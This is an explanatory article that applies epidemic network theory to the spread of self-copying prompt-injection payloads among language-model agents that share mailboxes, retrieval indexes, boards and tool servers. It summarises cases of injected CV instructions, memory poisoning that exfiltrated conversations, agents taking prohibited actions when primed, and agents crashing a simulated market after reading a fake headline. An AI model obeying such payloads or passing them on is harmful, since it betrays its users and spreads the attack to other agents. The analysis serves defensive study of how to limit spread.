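# The contact network of language-model agents: shared inboxes, retrieval stores and tool servers

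## Agents, shared resources and epidemic thresholds

A language-model agent is a program that uses a large language model to pursue a task over several steps. At each step, the model receives a text, called its context, and continues it. The continuation may include a request to use a tool, such as to send an email, run a command or open a web page. Ordinary software carries out the request and adds the result to the context, and the model runs again. The context therefore accumulates text from many sources, including the operator's standing instructions, the user's task and the tool results.

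Agents that never message each other directly can still affect one another through shared resources. A mailbox, file, search index, web page, message board or tool server is a shared resource when more than one agent can read it or write to it. The routes by which one agent's text can reach another agent's context form a contact network, like the handshakes and shared rooms through which people catch colds. If a text leads the agents that read it to pass it on, epidemic models apply to it. In these models, a few very well-connected members can affect the text's spread more than the average number of contacts does.

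### How outside text reaches an agent

An email assistant fetches new messages through its mail tool and receives their full text, whoever wrote them. A browsing agent opens a page and receives its text, sometimes including words that a human visitor would not see. With a retrieval store, software searches a collection for the passages closest in meaning to the current question and places them beside it in the agent's context, without the agent having to choose a document. When an agent uses a tool server, it reads the tool descriptions before it calls a tool and the results afterwards. The descriptions are useless if the agent ignores them. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from Google, NVIDIA and several universities, among others, points out that agents have to follow some of the text they receive in order to work at all.

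Text can also outlast the session in which it arrived. One attack in that paper's collection used a web page or document to plant an instruction in the "Memories" feature of ChatGPT's macOS app. The app loaded its memories in each new conversation, so a single reading was enough to make it send the user's later conversations to the attacker's server.

A resource can be shared without anyone intending it. Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, started two containers with the default set-up of mini-SWE-agent, a coding agent. The containers were supposed to be separate, but both were on the same internal network. The researchers ran a small service in one container, and the other retrieved three newly made markers from it intact. They supplied the address by hand and used no language model, so the test shows that the route exists, but not whether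 an agent would find it.

This matters largely because a model can't reliably treat incoming text purely as material to work on. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter's system that asks a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to approve it, and the model may follow that instruction. This is called prompt injection. David C contrasts it with SQL injection, an older attack on databases. Database software can accept a query and a user's input through separate channels, so that it never runs the input as a command. A language model receives both instructions and data through one channel. It predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the tokens so far, and nothing in that operation marks some of them as instructions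 and others as data.

Developers can train a model to prioritize its operator, or put markers around untrusted passages, and both help. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* reports that persistent attackers have kept getting past such measures. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) proves that perfect prevention is impossible in models that represent instructions and data in the same space without an enforced separation.

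Imperfect prevention can still be very good. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gives figures from Anthropic's documentation of its model Claude Opus 5. Attackers succeeded in none of 129 browser test scenarios. In a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, their success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0%, compared with 5.5% for the earlier Opus 4.8. Attacks on models like these will rarely succeed, and whether a rare success can spread depends on the network.

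### Texts that copy themselves

Here, a payload is text that changes what an agent does and may lead it to pass the text on. Researchers have demonstrated payloads that copy themselves from agent to agent in controlled settings. *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a chain of short meetings. In each meeting, an affected agent and a fresh one could exchange messages, and the software then wiped their conversation. A second model checked whether the fresh agent's saved files now held the payload and directions likely to make the agent spread it. Newly affected agents went on to the next round. The most successful payloads kept up a roughly steady rate of infection from one round to the next, which an epidemic needs.

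Results varied widely with the model and its instructions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was immune, while GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Agents with a task spread payloads less, often because a carrier was occupied with its task files and failed to pass the payload on. A short warning in an agent's standing instructions stopped nearly all spread. Papadopoulos and colleagues call the risk "real but currently limited", which seems fair given these results.

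They also offer a rule of thumb. If each meeting passes on the payload with probability p, the payload tends to spread when agents meet more than 1/p others. At p = 0.55, close to what they measured for carriers that reload the payload at the start of every session, two contacts are enough. At p = 0.02, it takes more than fifty. The rule is sound when all agents have about the same number of contacts, but can be badly wrong otherwise.

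### Degree and transmissibility

In the contact network, each agent is a node, and a link joins any two agents that can pass text to each other. For now, this ignores that reading and writing are separate abilities. The degree of a node is its number of links, and the degree distribution gives the share p_k of nodes with each degree k.

If links form at random, the degrees follow a Poisson distribution and bunch around their mean. In a heavy-tailed distribution, large values are far more common than in an exponential one. The best-known kind is the power law, in which the share of nodes with degree k is proportional to k^−γ. With γ = 2.5, nodes become about 5.7 times rarer each time the degree doubles, whether from 10 to 20 links or from 10,000 to 20,000. Under an exponential distribution, doubling from 10,000 to 20,000 would leave almost no nodes. A hub is a node with far more links than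 is typical.

*The spread of epidemic disease on networks* (Newman, 2002) defines transmissibility, T, as the probability that an affected node passes a payload along a given link at some point while the node stays affected. If each message has an independent 1% chance of passing the payload on, and an affected agent sends its neighbour twenty messages before someone cleans it up, then T = 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. A test of single attempts can therefore make a payload look much less likely to spread than it is over a long-lived link.

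For agents, T also combines several events that can fail separately. The payload has to reach the recipient's context, and the recipient has to act on it and pass it on. Wu and colleagues measured only whether the recipient acts. On ordinary tasks, agents in four model set-ups took prohibited actions in 0–5% of cases. When they inserted an unsafe, half-finished piece of work into an agent's history and told it to continue, the figure rose to 40–95%. Those conditions are about as favourable as a payload could get, so these percentages shouldn't be used as estimates of T. But the results do show that an agent's good behaviour on clean inputs is poor evidence that it will resist bad ones.

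### Where the threshold comes from

The branching number, which epidemiologists call the reproduction number, is the mean number of other agents that one affected agent affects early in an outbreak. If it is below 1, each generation of cases is smaller than the last and the outbreak dies out. A large outbreak is possible only if it is above 1. The epidemic threshold, T_c, is the transmissibility at which the branching number equals 1.

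The branching number differs from T times the mean degree for two reasons. First, a payload reaches a node over a link from an agent already affected, so a node of degree k has only k − 1 links along which to pass it on. The second reason has a larger effect: a random link is more likely to lead to a well-connected node, because more links end there. A node with 100 links is a hundred times as likely to be reached as a node with one. The chance of arriving at a node of degree k is therefore k·p_k/⟨k⟩, where angle brackets denote an average over all nodes.

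Multiplying that chance by the k − 1 onward links and summing over k gives a mean of (⟨k²⟩ − ⟨k⟩)/⟨k⟩ onward links. Each carries the payload with probability T. Setting the product equal to 1 gives the threshold:

T_c = ⟨k⟩ / (⟨k²⟩ − ⟨k⟩)

Newman derives this formula for a large network that is random except for its degrees, where a node can be affected only once. Such a network has no short loops, so a payload is rarely sent to an agent that it has already reached by another route. Real offices and software teams have many loops, so the formula is best used as a first estimate of how uneven contacts affect spread.

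Two networks with the same mean degree of 4 can have very different epidemic thresholds. If the degrees are Poisson, ⟨k²⟩ = 20 and the threshold is T_c = 4/16 = 0.25. If 99% of nodes have 3 links and 1% have 103, ⟨k²⟩ = 115 and T_c = 4/111, or about 0.036, roughly a seventh of the Poisson value. The threshold is lower because the hubs hold about 26% of all link ends, so a payload following a link reaches a hub roughly one time in four and can then spread along 102 other links.

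At T = 0.05, the Poisson network has a branching number of 0.2, and the average outbreak affects 1.25 agents, counting the first. The network with hubs has a branching number of about 1.39, so a large outbreak is possible.

Even when an epidemic is possible, it may be unlikely or do little damage. In this example, Newman's equations for the size of an epidemic imply that an outbreak starting at a random agent has only about a 3% chance of taking off. If it does take off, it reaches about 3% of the agents, including more than half of the hubs. An outbreak starting at a hub has a better than even chance of taking off. The threshold therefore determines whether a payload can keep spreading, while the damage depends a good deal on what the hubs are and what they have access to.

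Hubs can also be harmless. Newman finds that no epidemic is possible, whatever the degree distribution, if transmissibility is inversely proportional to the affected node's degree. An agent that answers ten messages a day, however many correspondents it has, comes close to this case, because each added link reduces the average traffic per link. A public web page has no such limit, since every reader can get the same text.

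### When the threshold vanishes

In the example with hubs, the threshold was low but still well above zero. Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani (2001) found in *Epidemic spreading in scale-free networks* that when degrees follow a power law with an exponent between 2 and 3, the threshold tends to zero as the network grows. This is because ⟨k⟩ settles to a fixed value as nodes are added, while ⟨k²⟩ keeps growing, since larger hubs appear and their degrees are squared. Any payload with a transmissibility above zero can then spread in a large enough network. Finite networks keep a small positive threshold. For an exponent of 2.5 and about 10,000 nodes, Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani reported in *Epidemic dynamics in finite size scale-free networks* that it is roughly a tenth of the threshold for a network with the same mean degree and no variation in degree.

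In the 2001 simulations, which ran on networks of up to 8.5 million nodes, weak infections persisted but affected only a tiny share of nodes at any time.

Those simulations allow recovered nodes to be reinfected, but the formula for T_c assumes that they cannot be. An agent that keeps a lasting note of an attack may be immune afterwards, but one whose operator only clears its context can encounter the same payload when it reopens the mailbox. Castellano and Pastor-Satorras (2010), in *Thresholds for epidemic spreading in networks*, compared the two cases. They found that if nodes can be infected only once, the threshold vanishes only for exponents up to 3, but if nodes can be reinfected, it vanishes in any network whose largest hub keeps growing with network size, even at exponents well above 3. This happens because the largest hub and its neighbours keep reinfecting one another and spread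 the infection to the rest of the network.

All of this depends on using the right network, which the 2001 paper may not have done. It tried to explain why computer viruses of the late 1990s survived for months at low levels, and argued that viruses attached to email should spread over connections shaped like the Internet's. But address books determine who receives an email, and a network of address books may have quite different hubs from the network of cables and routers that carries it. The problem is worse for agents, because a mail server, an index or a tool server can each connect thousands of them, and those connections may not all be able to carry a payload. Calculating a threshold for deployed agents therefore requires knowing which links carry payloads and how unevenly those links are distributed.

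## Agents and resources as a two-sided network

Suppose an affected agent maintains a project wiki and adds a payload to the page about deployment. The payload goes no further until a second agent opens that page, perhaps days later while working on something else. If the payload influences the second agent, that agent may copy the payload into whatever it writes next. Spreading this way takes a write and a read, and either can fail. The first agent might not edit the wiki, or a filter might remove its edit. The second might skip the page, or read it and carry on with its task.

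To separate writing from reading, the network needs two kinds of node, agents and resources, with links only between an agent and a resource. This makes it two-sided, or bipartite. A write link lets an agent put text into a resource, and a read link lets an agent receive text from one. An agent can have one or both kinds of link to the same resource.

### Who writes and who reads

What a resource can do for a payload depends mostly on how many agents stand on each side of it.

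| Resource | Agents that write | Agents that read | Where a payload can go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private file | Its owner | Its owner | Back to the same agent in a later session |
| Mailbox | Any agent with the address | Usually one | To the owner, then wherever the owner writes |
| Shared index | Any agent whose documents enter it | Any agent that searches it | To agents whose searches return the passage |
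| Read-only page | None | Possibly very many | From the page's author to its readers |
| Open board | Many | Many | From any member to the others |
| Tool without memory | Each caller, for one call | The same caller | Back to that caller |
| Tool with memory | Callers whose input it stores | Callers that receive stored input | From one caller to another |

These labels describe what a resource does in practice, which can differ from its access settings. If a company's search index includes all incoming mail, anyone who can email the company has a write link to the index, though no administrator granted one. A read-only page becomes a board once it displays comments. A private file stops being private when a synchronisation tool copies it to a shared folder.

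Tools differ in whether they can carry text between callers. A unit converter that stores nothing can't pass one caller's text to another. Its operator's text still reaches every caller through the tool's description and results, so for the operator it works like a read-only page. A ticket tracker is also called as a tool, but it works like a board because it keeps what callers send and shows it to others.

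In some designs, agents cannot choose what they read. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) audits the released code of seven trading-agent designs. One of them, StockAgent, puts every agent's forum post unfiltered into all the other agents' prompts the next day. The agents also share an order book, so each trade can move a price that all of them read. A trade is therefore a kind of write too, although a price cannot contain self-copying text.

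### The threshold when links work both ways

The mathematics is simplest if every agent can both read and write to each resource it uses. Let T_w be the probability that an affected agent writes the payload to a given resource it uses. Let T_r be the probability that a resource holding the payload affects a given agent that uses it.

Suppose the payload has just reached an agent through some resource. As in a network of agents alone, this agent probably has more links than average, and it can pass the payload on over all of them except the one by which the payload came. The mean number of other resources it can write to is

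κ_A = ⟨k(k − 1)⟩ / ⟨k⟩,

where the averages run over agents. When the agent writes, the argument repeats on the other side. The payload is more likely to land in a crowded resource than in a quiet one, and there it finds on average κ_R further agents, given by the same formula with averages over resources. One affected agent therefore affects T_w·κ_A·T_r·κ_R others on average, and a large outbreak is possible when

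T_w·T_r·κ_A·κ_R > 1.

Newman, Strogatz and Watts (2001), in *Random graphs with arbitrary degree distributions and their applications*, derived this condition for the case where every link transmits, using film actors and their films as an example. Their argument was heuristic, but *Giant Component in Random Multipartite Graphs with Given Degree Sequences* (2013) proved a theorem that includes their condition as a special case. Newman extended the condition to include the two transmissibilities, for a disease that passes between men and women.

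If every agent uses three resources and every resource has ten users, then κ_A = 2 and κ_R = 9, and T_w·T_r has to exceed 1/18, or about 0.056. If the mean stays at ten users but 99% of resources have 5 users and 1% have 505, κ_R rises to about 257 and the threshold falls to about 0.002, even though every agent still uses three resources.

The threshold depends only on the product of the transmissibilities, but how that product is split between T_w and T_r affects what an observer would see. Consider again the uniform network with T_w·T_r = 0.1 and a branching number of 1.8. If affected agents rarely write the payload (T_w = 0.1) but every agent that reads it is affected, an outbreak starting from one agent fails at the first step 73% of the time. If affected agents always write the payload and one reader in ten is affected, the first step fails only about 6% of the time. A payload that is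 rarely written could therefore fail repeatedly in tests and still be able to spread widely.

### Wards and caregivers

A hospital has much the same structure. *Applying Network Theory to Epidemics* (Meyers, Newman and colleagues, 2003) models a 1999 outbreak of mycoplasma pneumonia in a psychiatric institution with 15 wards and 440 employees. In the model, patients stay on one ward, so only caregivers can carry the infection between wards. Caregivers correspond to agents and wards to resources. A ward counts as infected when someone on it catches the disease.

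The illness reached all 15 wards, although only 82 of the 440 employees had a diagnosis. The model reproduced that pattern only when an infected caregiver was about ten times as likely to infect a ward as an infected ward was to infect a caregiver. Caregivers were hard to infect, but they still carried most of the infection between wards.

Meyers and colleagues assumed that staff were assigned to wards at random, which gives Poisson degrees on both sides. Each κ then equals the mean degree, and the branching number is the product of the two transmission probabilities, the mean number of wards per caregiver and the mean number of caregivers per ward. With 440 caregivers and 15 wards, the two means are proportional, so halving the mean number of wards per caregiver cuts the branching number to a quarter. The paper used transmission probabilities of 0.6 from caregiver to ward and 0.06 from ward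 to caregiver. With these values, the branching number is about 9.5 if caregivers average three wards and barely above 1 if they average one. If every caregiver worked on exactly one ward, κ for caregivers would be zero and the disease could not leave its first ward.

Meyers and colleagues therefore recommended confining caregivers to one ward or very few. Limiting agents similarly, for example to one project's files each, would work even if nobody could make the model more resistant. The specific probabilities are less reliable, because values from 0.2 to 1 in one direction and from 0.03 to 0.1 in the other fit this one outbreak.

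### A heavy tail on one side

Because κ_A and κ_R multiply, increasing either one alone lowers the threshold. If the number of users per resource follows a power law with an exponent between 2 and 3, the threshold tends to zero as the network grows, as it does in a network of agents alone. This holds however little the agents differ in the number of resources they use, as long as some of them use at least two.

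Gómez-Gardeñes, Latora and colleagues worked this out for sexual contact between men and women in *Spreading of sexually transmitted diseases in heterosexual populations* (2007). Surveys of sexual partners often gave an exponent below 3 for one sex and above 3 for the other; in Britain, the exponents for lifetime partners were 2.46 for men and 3.09 for women. Their model allows reinfection, and its threshold contains ⟨k²⟩ where the formula above has ⟨k(k − 1)⟩. The threshold still disappears if ⟨k²⟩ grows without limit on only one side. The review *Epidemic processes in complex networks* (2014) states the same rule, and *Multi-state epidemic processes on complex networks* reports it for people and mosquitoes.

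When only one side of a finite network has a heavy tail, the threshold falls rather slowly as the population grows. For example, one side might have an exponent of 2.5 and the other a tail thinner than an exponent of 3, with equal transmission rates in both directions. The scaling rules that Gómez-Gardeñes and colleagues derive then imply that making the population a thousand times larger lowers the critical rate by a factor of about 3. Pooling all the nodes would give a factor of 10. For a million people with the British exponents, the correct threshold is 130% higher than the pooled one. Treating agents and resources as interchangeable nodes would overstate the danger in the same way.

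Limiting how many connections a node can have can raise the epidemic threshold a lot. In Newman's example, the number of partners follows a power law with an exponent of 3 on both sides of the network, and transmission is equally likely in both directions. Cutting off the distribution at around 100 partners affects only 1.3% of people but raises the critical transmissibility from zero to 0.52. The equivalent for agents would be to cap both the number of agents that can use one resource and the number of resources one agent can use.

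### Separating reading from writing

Read and write access differ for most resources in the table, so their links need directions. For each resource, let w be the number of agents that can write to it and r the number that can read it. For each agent, let x be the number of resources it reads and y the number it writes to.

An affected agent's text arrives at a resource over a write link, so the chance of arriving at a particular resource is proportional to w. The text then faces r readers. Averaged over arrivals, that makes ⟨wr⟩/⟨w⟩ readers. The payload reaches its next agent over a read link, with a chance proportional to x, and that agent writes to y resources. The average there is ⟨xy⟩/⟨x⟩. The branching number is therefore

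T_w·T_r·(⟨wr⟩/⟨w⟩)·(⟨xy⟩/⟨x⟩).

Sun, Liu and Bianconi (2026), in *Directionality and node heterogeneity reshape criticality in hypergraph percolation*, reach an equivalent expression for directed hypergraphs, in which each link runs from a set of input nodes to a set of output nodes. A resource is such a link, from its writers to its readers. Their model deletes nodes and links at random, and the probabilities of surviving deletion appear where T_w and T_r stand here. (They divide by ⟨r⟩ and ⟨y⟩ instead of ⟨w⟩ and ⟨x⟩. The result is the same, because agents and resources must agree on the total number of read links and of write links.)

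If every resource has one writer and one reader, each resource is a one-way link between two agents, and the formula for the branching number reduces to T_w·T_r·⟨xy⟩/⟨x⟩. This matches the condition for ordinary directed networks given in *Percolation in Directed Scale-Free Networks* by Schwartz, Cohen and colleagues.

The directed formula has no "minus one" because, as Schwartz and colleagues explain, arriving at a node in a one-way network doesn't use up any of its outgoing links. Leaving it out is right only if a payload rarely returns to the agent it came from. If two agents share one file and use nothing else, then w = r = 2 and x = y = 1, and the directed formula gives a branching number of 2 when both steps always succeed. But the second agent has nobody left to affect, so the correct number is zero, which the two-way formula gives. The error is trivial for a board with a thousand members,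 but it can change the conclusion for a small team's documents.

Many real networks will mix one-way and two-way links. *Generalized percolation in random directed networks* finds that in such networks, two-way links help create a large region in which every node can reach every other. With power-law degrees, a vanishingly small share of two-way links is enough to create this region.

### Random wiring

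Both formulas assume that links form at random given the degrees. They also assume that a second copy of the payload in the same place has no effect, which is doubtful when several agents in a group repeat it.

Newman and colleagues compared random two-sided networks with real ones. For company directors and the boards they sat on, the random model predicted an average of 14.53 fellow directors each, and the true figure was 14.44. For physicists and their papers, it predicted 16.74 co-authors, but the true figure was 9.27, probably because physicists keep working with the same people. Agents on a project team seem likely to resemble the physicists, since they would repeatedly meet one another in the same documents, and the random model would count those meetings as new contacts.

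The network-wide average can also underestimate how well a payload persists. Directors who sat on many boards tended to sit with others who did the same. If heavily connected agents cluster like this, a payload might persist among them even when the average is below the threshold.

Mailboxes violate the assumption more directly, because an agent whose address thousands of others know may also write to thousands. The formula matches mailboxes to owners at random, which ignores this correlation. A better model treats each sender's route into a mailbox as a separate one-way link, so that the owner's x counts its possible senders and ⟨xy⟩ includes the correlation.

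Anyone who knows the actual links can avoid much of this averaging. Sun and colleagues also have equations that pass probabilities from node to node. Their predictions agreed closely with simulations on the metabolic network of the bacterium *E. coli*, which has 1,805 substances, 2,253 reactions and a lot of clustering. A formula built from four averages is unlikely to be as accurate for a real office.

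### Popular pages and busy boards

Each resource contributes to ⟨wr⟩ the product of its agent writers and agent readers, so having many readers is not enough. A page with a million agent readers and no agent writers contributes zero, while a board that 1,200 agents both read and write contributes 1,200 × 1,200, or 1.44 million. Ranking resources by readership would put the page first, even though the board does more to sustain an outbreak.

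A few write links can change that. If two agents have permission to edit the popular page, its contribution is 2 million, more than the board's. But the formula averages over many resources, and a single page of this kind can spread a payload to its million readers only once. To spread further, the payload needs other writable resources.

If a resource's number of writers is uncorrelated with its number of readers, ⟨wr⟩ equals ⟨w⟩⟨r⟩, and a write reaches ⟨r⟩ readers on average. A heavy tail in readership then does not change the threshold. The threshold falls if the most-read resources also tend to be the most-written. The same holds for agents, with x and y in place of w and r.

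Schwartz and colleagues measured the effect of such a tendency among the web pages of Notre Dame University, which averaged about 4.6 incoming and 4.6 outgoing links. If a page's two link counts were unrelated, their product would average about 21, but the measured average was about 200. The higher value lowers the threshold from roughly 0.22 to 0.02.

They also found that when both counts follow power laws and larger values of one go with larger values of the other, the threshold vanishes if the two exponents, each reduced by 2, multiply to 1 or less. For resources with a readership exponent of 2.5, the threshold could therefore vanish even with a writer exponent as high as 4, which gives a fairly thin tail. Some fixed share of the resources following this pattern would be enough.

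Later work also finds that matching matters. *Epidemic thresholds in directed complex networks* (2011) finds that the threshold approaches zero as incoming and outgoing degrees become more correlated. *Directed extended-range percolation* (2026) lets connections pass through untrusted intermediate nodes. It also finds that uncorrelated networks keep a finite threshold, while maximally correlated ones with exponents up to 3 can lose it. An agent that forwards a message without acting on it would be such an intermediate node.

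This suggests a way to reduce spread without removing any links. Suppose every agent reads ten resources and writes to ten, so that ⟨xy⟩/⟨x⟩ = 10. If instead half the agents read twenty and write to none, while the other half write to twenty and read none, the number of links is the same but the branching number is zero. However, the writers usually need to know what the readers found. If the readers pass this on as free text, the channel that carries it is itself a shared resource and reconnects the two halves.

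Reading and writing also create different risks for an individual agent. *Network-based analysis of stochastic SIR epidemic models with random and proportionate mixing* (Kenah and Robins, 2007) shows that a node's chance of starting an epidemic depends on which nodes can be reached from it, while its chance of catching one depends on which nodes can reach it. A monitoring agent that reads only a private sensor and posts alerts to several boards could start an outbreak if someone tampered with the sensor, but it would never catch one from other agents. A research assistant that reads the whole web and reports only to its user could catch an infection from what it reads, but it would not spread it to other agents.

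### Common-source exposure

A resource that no agent writes to can still harm many agents. If a million agents read a page and the payload on it works on 2% of them, it affects 20,000 agents. This is common-source exposure, like food poisoning at a banquet. The number of agents affected depends on the readership and T_r, and no agent has to pass the payload on.

Wang and Saxena simulated a financial version. They first measured how three language models responded to one fake headline about a stock, then let agents with those responses trade in a simulated market. The headline reached most agents' news feeds directly. With 100 agents following the DeepSeek model's responses, the price fell by at least 5% in 2% of runs. With 200 agents it did so in 92% of runs, and with 300 or more it did so in every run, whichever of the three models the agents followed. One model, GPT-5.6 Luna, never traded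 on price movements without a headline, so its agents caused the fall by reading the same headline at about the same time, without needing to react to one another's trades.

The simulation also shows that simultaneous reading matters mainly because it leads agents to act at the same time. When 400 agents made decisions at widely varying intervals, they crashed the market in only 13% of runs. Requiring a second source to confirm the headline eliminated the agents' effect, because the false report had only one source.

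Onward spread can add to the cases from a common source even below the epidemic threshold. If the branching number through other resources is 0.5, each of the 20,000 agents affected by the page leads on average to one more case over all later generations, for a total of about 40,000. Removing the page would stop new exposures from it but wouldn't clear the copies that agents had already written elsewhere.

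Wang and Saxena also calculate, from published injection rates, that a channel read by ten agents would let one compromised agent start an outbreak even against the most resistant leading model in the benchmark they used. Ten readers are enough for several agents to be affected at once, but the outbreak will continue only if those agents also write to channels with enough readers, and we can't tell from a count of readers whether they do.

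## What is lost when the network is reduced to agents alone

Most network analysis tools are designed for one kind of node. Researchers with two-sided data therefore tend to use a projection, which links any two agents that share a resource and leaves out the resources. *Topics in social network analysis and network science* (2014), a review, notes that researchers rarely analyse two-sided networks directly.

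Epidemic theory gives a simple formula for the threshold in an agent-only contact network, based on how many links each agent has. Applying that formula to a projection can give a badly wrong answer when agents are connected through shared resources, even though the projection looks just like an agent-only network.

### One resource can supply most of the links

A resource with s members adds at most s(s − 1)/2 links to the projection, one for each pair of members. Ten agents that share a folder produce 45 links, and 1,000 agents that share a board produce 499,500.

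Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues (2026), in *Let There Be Claws*, studied the first twelve days of Moltbook, a public forum built for AI agents. They linked each of 10,191 agents to the communities in which it had posted. There were 759 communities but only 12,039 links, because most agents posted in just one community. In the projection, which links two agents if they posted in the same community, there were 31,995,740 links, joining 62% of all possible pairs. Most of these links came from one general-purpose community. When Price and colleagues left out every community with more than 100 members, the projection had 3,368 links. A wiki's front page can similarly produce most of the links in a network of co-editors.

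Thousands of agents look like hubs in the full Moltbook projection, though many of them have little in common except having posted once in the same place.

Nearly every pair of agents can also end up linked because sharing is common overall, not because of any one resource. In *Inferring monopartite projections of bipartite networks*, Saracco, Straka and colleagues (2016) linked 146 countries to the product classes they exported in significant amounts, out of 1,131 classes. Joining any two countries that shared at least one class linked 93–95% of all pairs, so an economist could learn almost nothing from the links.

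A projection also ignores who reads and who writes, which matters for payloads. A page that a million agents can read but not write to would produce about 500 billion links, none of which could carry a payload. Drawing links only from writers to readers fixes this, but the problems below remain.

### A heavier tail

Projecting a network can also make its degree distribution more uneven. In the earlier example, 99% of resources have 5 users and 1% have 505, so the large ones account for about half of the links between agents and resources. If each agent uses only one resource, about half the agents have 504 neighbours in the projection.

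Reducing the network to agents alone can give the number of neighbours per agent a heavier power-law tail than the number of users per resource. If the share of resources with s users falls as s^−γ, the chance that a given link leads to a resource with s users is proportional to s × s^−γ, or s^−(γ−1). An agent gains s − 1 neighbours from such a resource, so the tail of neighbour counts in the agent-only network can have an exponent of γ − 1. With γ = 3.5, resources become about 11 times rarer each time their number of users doubles, but agents become only about 5.7 times rarer each time their number of neighbours doubles.

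Vasques Filho and O'Neale (2018) give the general calculation in *Degree distributions of bipartite networks and their projections*. If no two agents share more than one resource, an agent's projected degree is the sum of s − 1 over the resources it uses, where s is the number of agents that use each resource. The distribution of that sum depends on how the number of resources varies across agents and how the number of agents varies across resources. Vasques Filho and O'Neale couldn't solve the equations for power laws, so they simulated networks that started with about 1,000 nodes on each side and had exponents of 2, 3, 4 or 5.

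When the agents' own distribution had the heavier tail, the projected degrees followed it. Otherwise the projected exponent was roughly γ − 1, where γ is the exponent for resource sizes. This is only a rule of thumb, as Vasques Filho and O'Neale call it, since they judged the slopes from plots and the networks were small enough that the largest degrees departed from those slopes. The argument above suggests a slightly different rule, in which the projected exponent is the smaller of γ − 1 and the agents' own exponent. The two rules agree for whole-number exponents, and the simulations used no others.

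The change of exponent matters for the epidemic threshold, which vanishes at exponents up to 3 in both the agent-only and the two-sided model. Applying the agent-only formula to projected degrees would give a vanishing threshold whenever resource sizes had an exponent of 4 or less. For exponents between 3 and 4, this result would be an artefact of the projection and would wrongly imply that any payload can spread in a large enough network.

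### Clustering and linked hubs

Any three agents that share a resource form a triangle in the projection. The clustering coefficient, the usual measure of this, is the share of cases where one agent is linked to two others and those two are also linked to each other, out of all cases where one agent is linked to two others. The coefficient is close to zero in a large random network of agents alone.

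Newman and colleagues calculated the clustering coefficient for projections of random two-sided networks. If the degrees on both sides are Poisson and agents use μ resources on average, the coefficient is 1/(μ + 1). With an average of three resources per agent, it is 0.25, however large the network. For company directors, their random model used the real numbers of boards per director and directors per board. It predicted a coefficient of 0.590, and the true figure was 0.588. Shared boards explain essentially all of the clustering, so the clustering is not evidence that directors introduce their colleagues to one another.

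On Moltbook, the clustering coefficient was 0.991 in the projection onto agents. Price and colleagues also built a network from comments, linking each commenter to the post's author, and its coefficient was 0.026. The comment network is incomplete because it includes at most 100 comments per post and no replies to comments. Even so, the large gap suggests that the near-perfect clustering comes from the projection and is weak evidence of whom the agents chose to answer.

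These triangles also distort the threshold. In the earlier network with three resources per agent and ten users per resource, the two-sided threshold is 1/18, or about 0.056. If no two agents share more than one resource, each has 27 neighbours in the projection. The agent-only formula counts 26 useful links for an agent reached over one link, which puts the threshold at 1/26, or about 0.038. But eight of those 26 links lead to other users of the resource through which the payload came, who already had a chance to read it there, so only 18 useful links remain.

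Projections also tend to link hubs to hubs, because agents that share a very large resource are all linked to one another and so all have a high degree. In the simulations by Vasques Filho and O'Neale, the wiring was random and every agent used the same number of resources. The correlation between the degrees of linked agents was still 0.47 when resource sizes followed a power law with an exponent of 3, compared with 0.07 when all resources were the same size. On Moltbook, the correlation was 0.81 in the projection and −0.09 in the comment network. A core of linked hubs can keep a payload spreading below the threshold, so a projection that falsely shows one could cause needless alarm.

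### Failures that many agents share

Projecting the network onto agents alone would also misrepresent transmission even if every agent had the right number of links. The projection treats each link as a separate chance of transmission, but the readers of a shared resource all depend on the same act of writing to it.

If a board has 101 members and one is affected, that agent might write the payload to the board with probability 0.1. Each of the other 100 members who reads the payload is then affected with probability 0.5. If all of them read the board, each has a 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 chance of being affected. A projection onto agents alone assigns this probability to each of 100 links, which gives an average of five further cases. The two-sided model gives the same average, since about 50 members are affected one time in ten and none otherwise.

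| | Projection | Two-sided model |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of further cases | 5 | 5 |
| Chance of at least one | 99.4% | 10% |
| Typical number if there are any | About 5 | About 50 |

The projection puts the chance of spread at 99.4% per trial, which makes ten trials without spread practically impossible. Someone who trusted it and saw such a run would conclude that the payload was harmless, but in the two-sided model this happens 35% of the time. The projection also understates the risk of a large outbreak, since it gives almost no chance of even 20 agents being affected at once.

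The two models' averages agree only for the first step. In the projection, each newly affected member has an independent chance of affecting each of the others, and the outbreak eventually reaches about 99% of the board. In the two-sided model, if further copies on the same board have no added effect, the outbreak stops at about half the members and reaches that level only one time in ten. Repeated copies may well have some effect on real agents, which would bring the two predictions closer.

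Lee, Alves and Amaral (2021), in *Spreader events and the limitations of projected networks for capturing dynamics*, simulated contagion on both projections and the full data for two real groups: 5,758 film producers linked by 2,009 films, and 76 doctors linked by the teams that covered a Chicago intensive care unit. For the producers, the projections consistently overestimated the number infected. For the doctors, they could overestimate or underestimate it, depending on how the simulation updated the network and the period it covered. Runs on the doctors' projections also varied far less from one another than runs on the full data.

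The doctors' result has a different cause from the board example. Each team had only two doctors, so projecting a team produced a single link and no triangles. But the projections merged teams from a week or more into one fixed network and lost their order. If doctor A works with B in March and B works with C in June, an infection can pass from A to C through B, but not from C to A. A fixed network allows both directions. Agents that use the same folder months apart pose the same problem, and keeping the resources in the network won't solve it unless the data also include times.

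### Keeping the resources or weighting the links

The simplest remedy is to keep the two-sided data and run the epidemic model on it. This often takes less storage too, because the two-sided data can have far fewer links than the projection (12,039 against 32 million for Moltbook). Lee and colleagues found that even crude artificial networks that kept the teams came much closer to the real contagion patterns than projections did.

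Nobody can reliably reconstruct the shared resources from the network of agents alone. *Basic Notions for the Analysis of Large Affiliation Networks / Bipartite Graphs* points out that many different two-sided networks have the same projection. For example, three agents form a triangle whether they all share one file or each pair shares a different file. Recording how many resources each pair shares doesn't distinguish these cases, because the number is one for every pair in both. *Bi-clique Communities* (2007) notes more generally that even a fully weighted projection contains only information about pairs.

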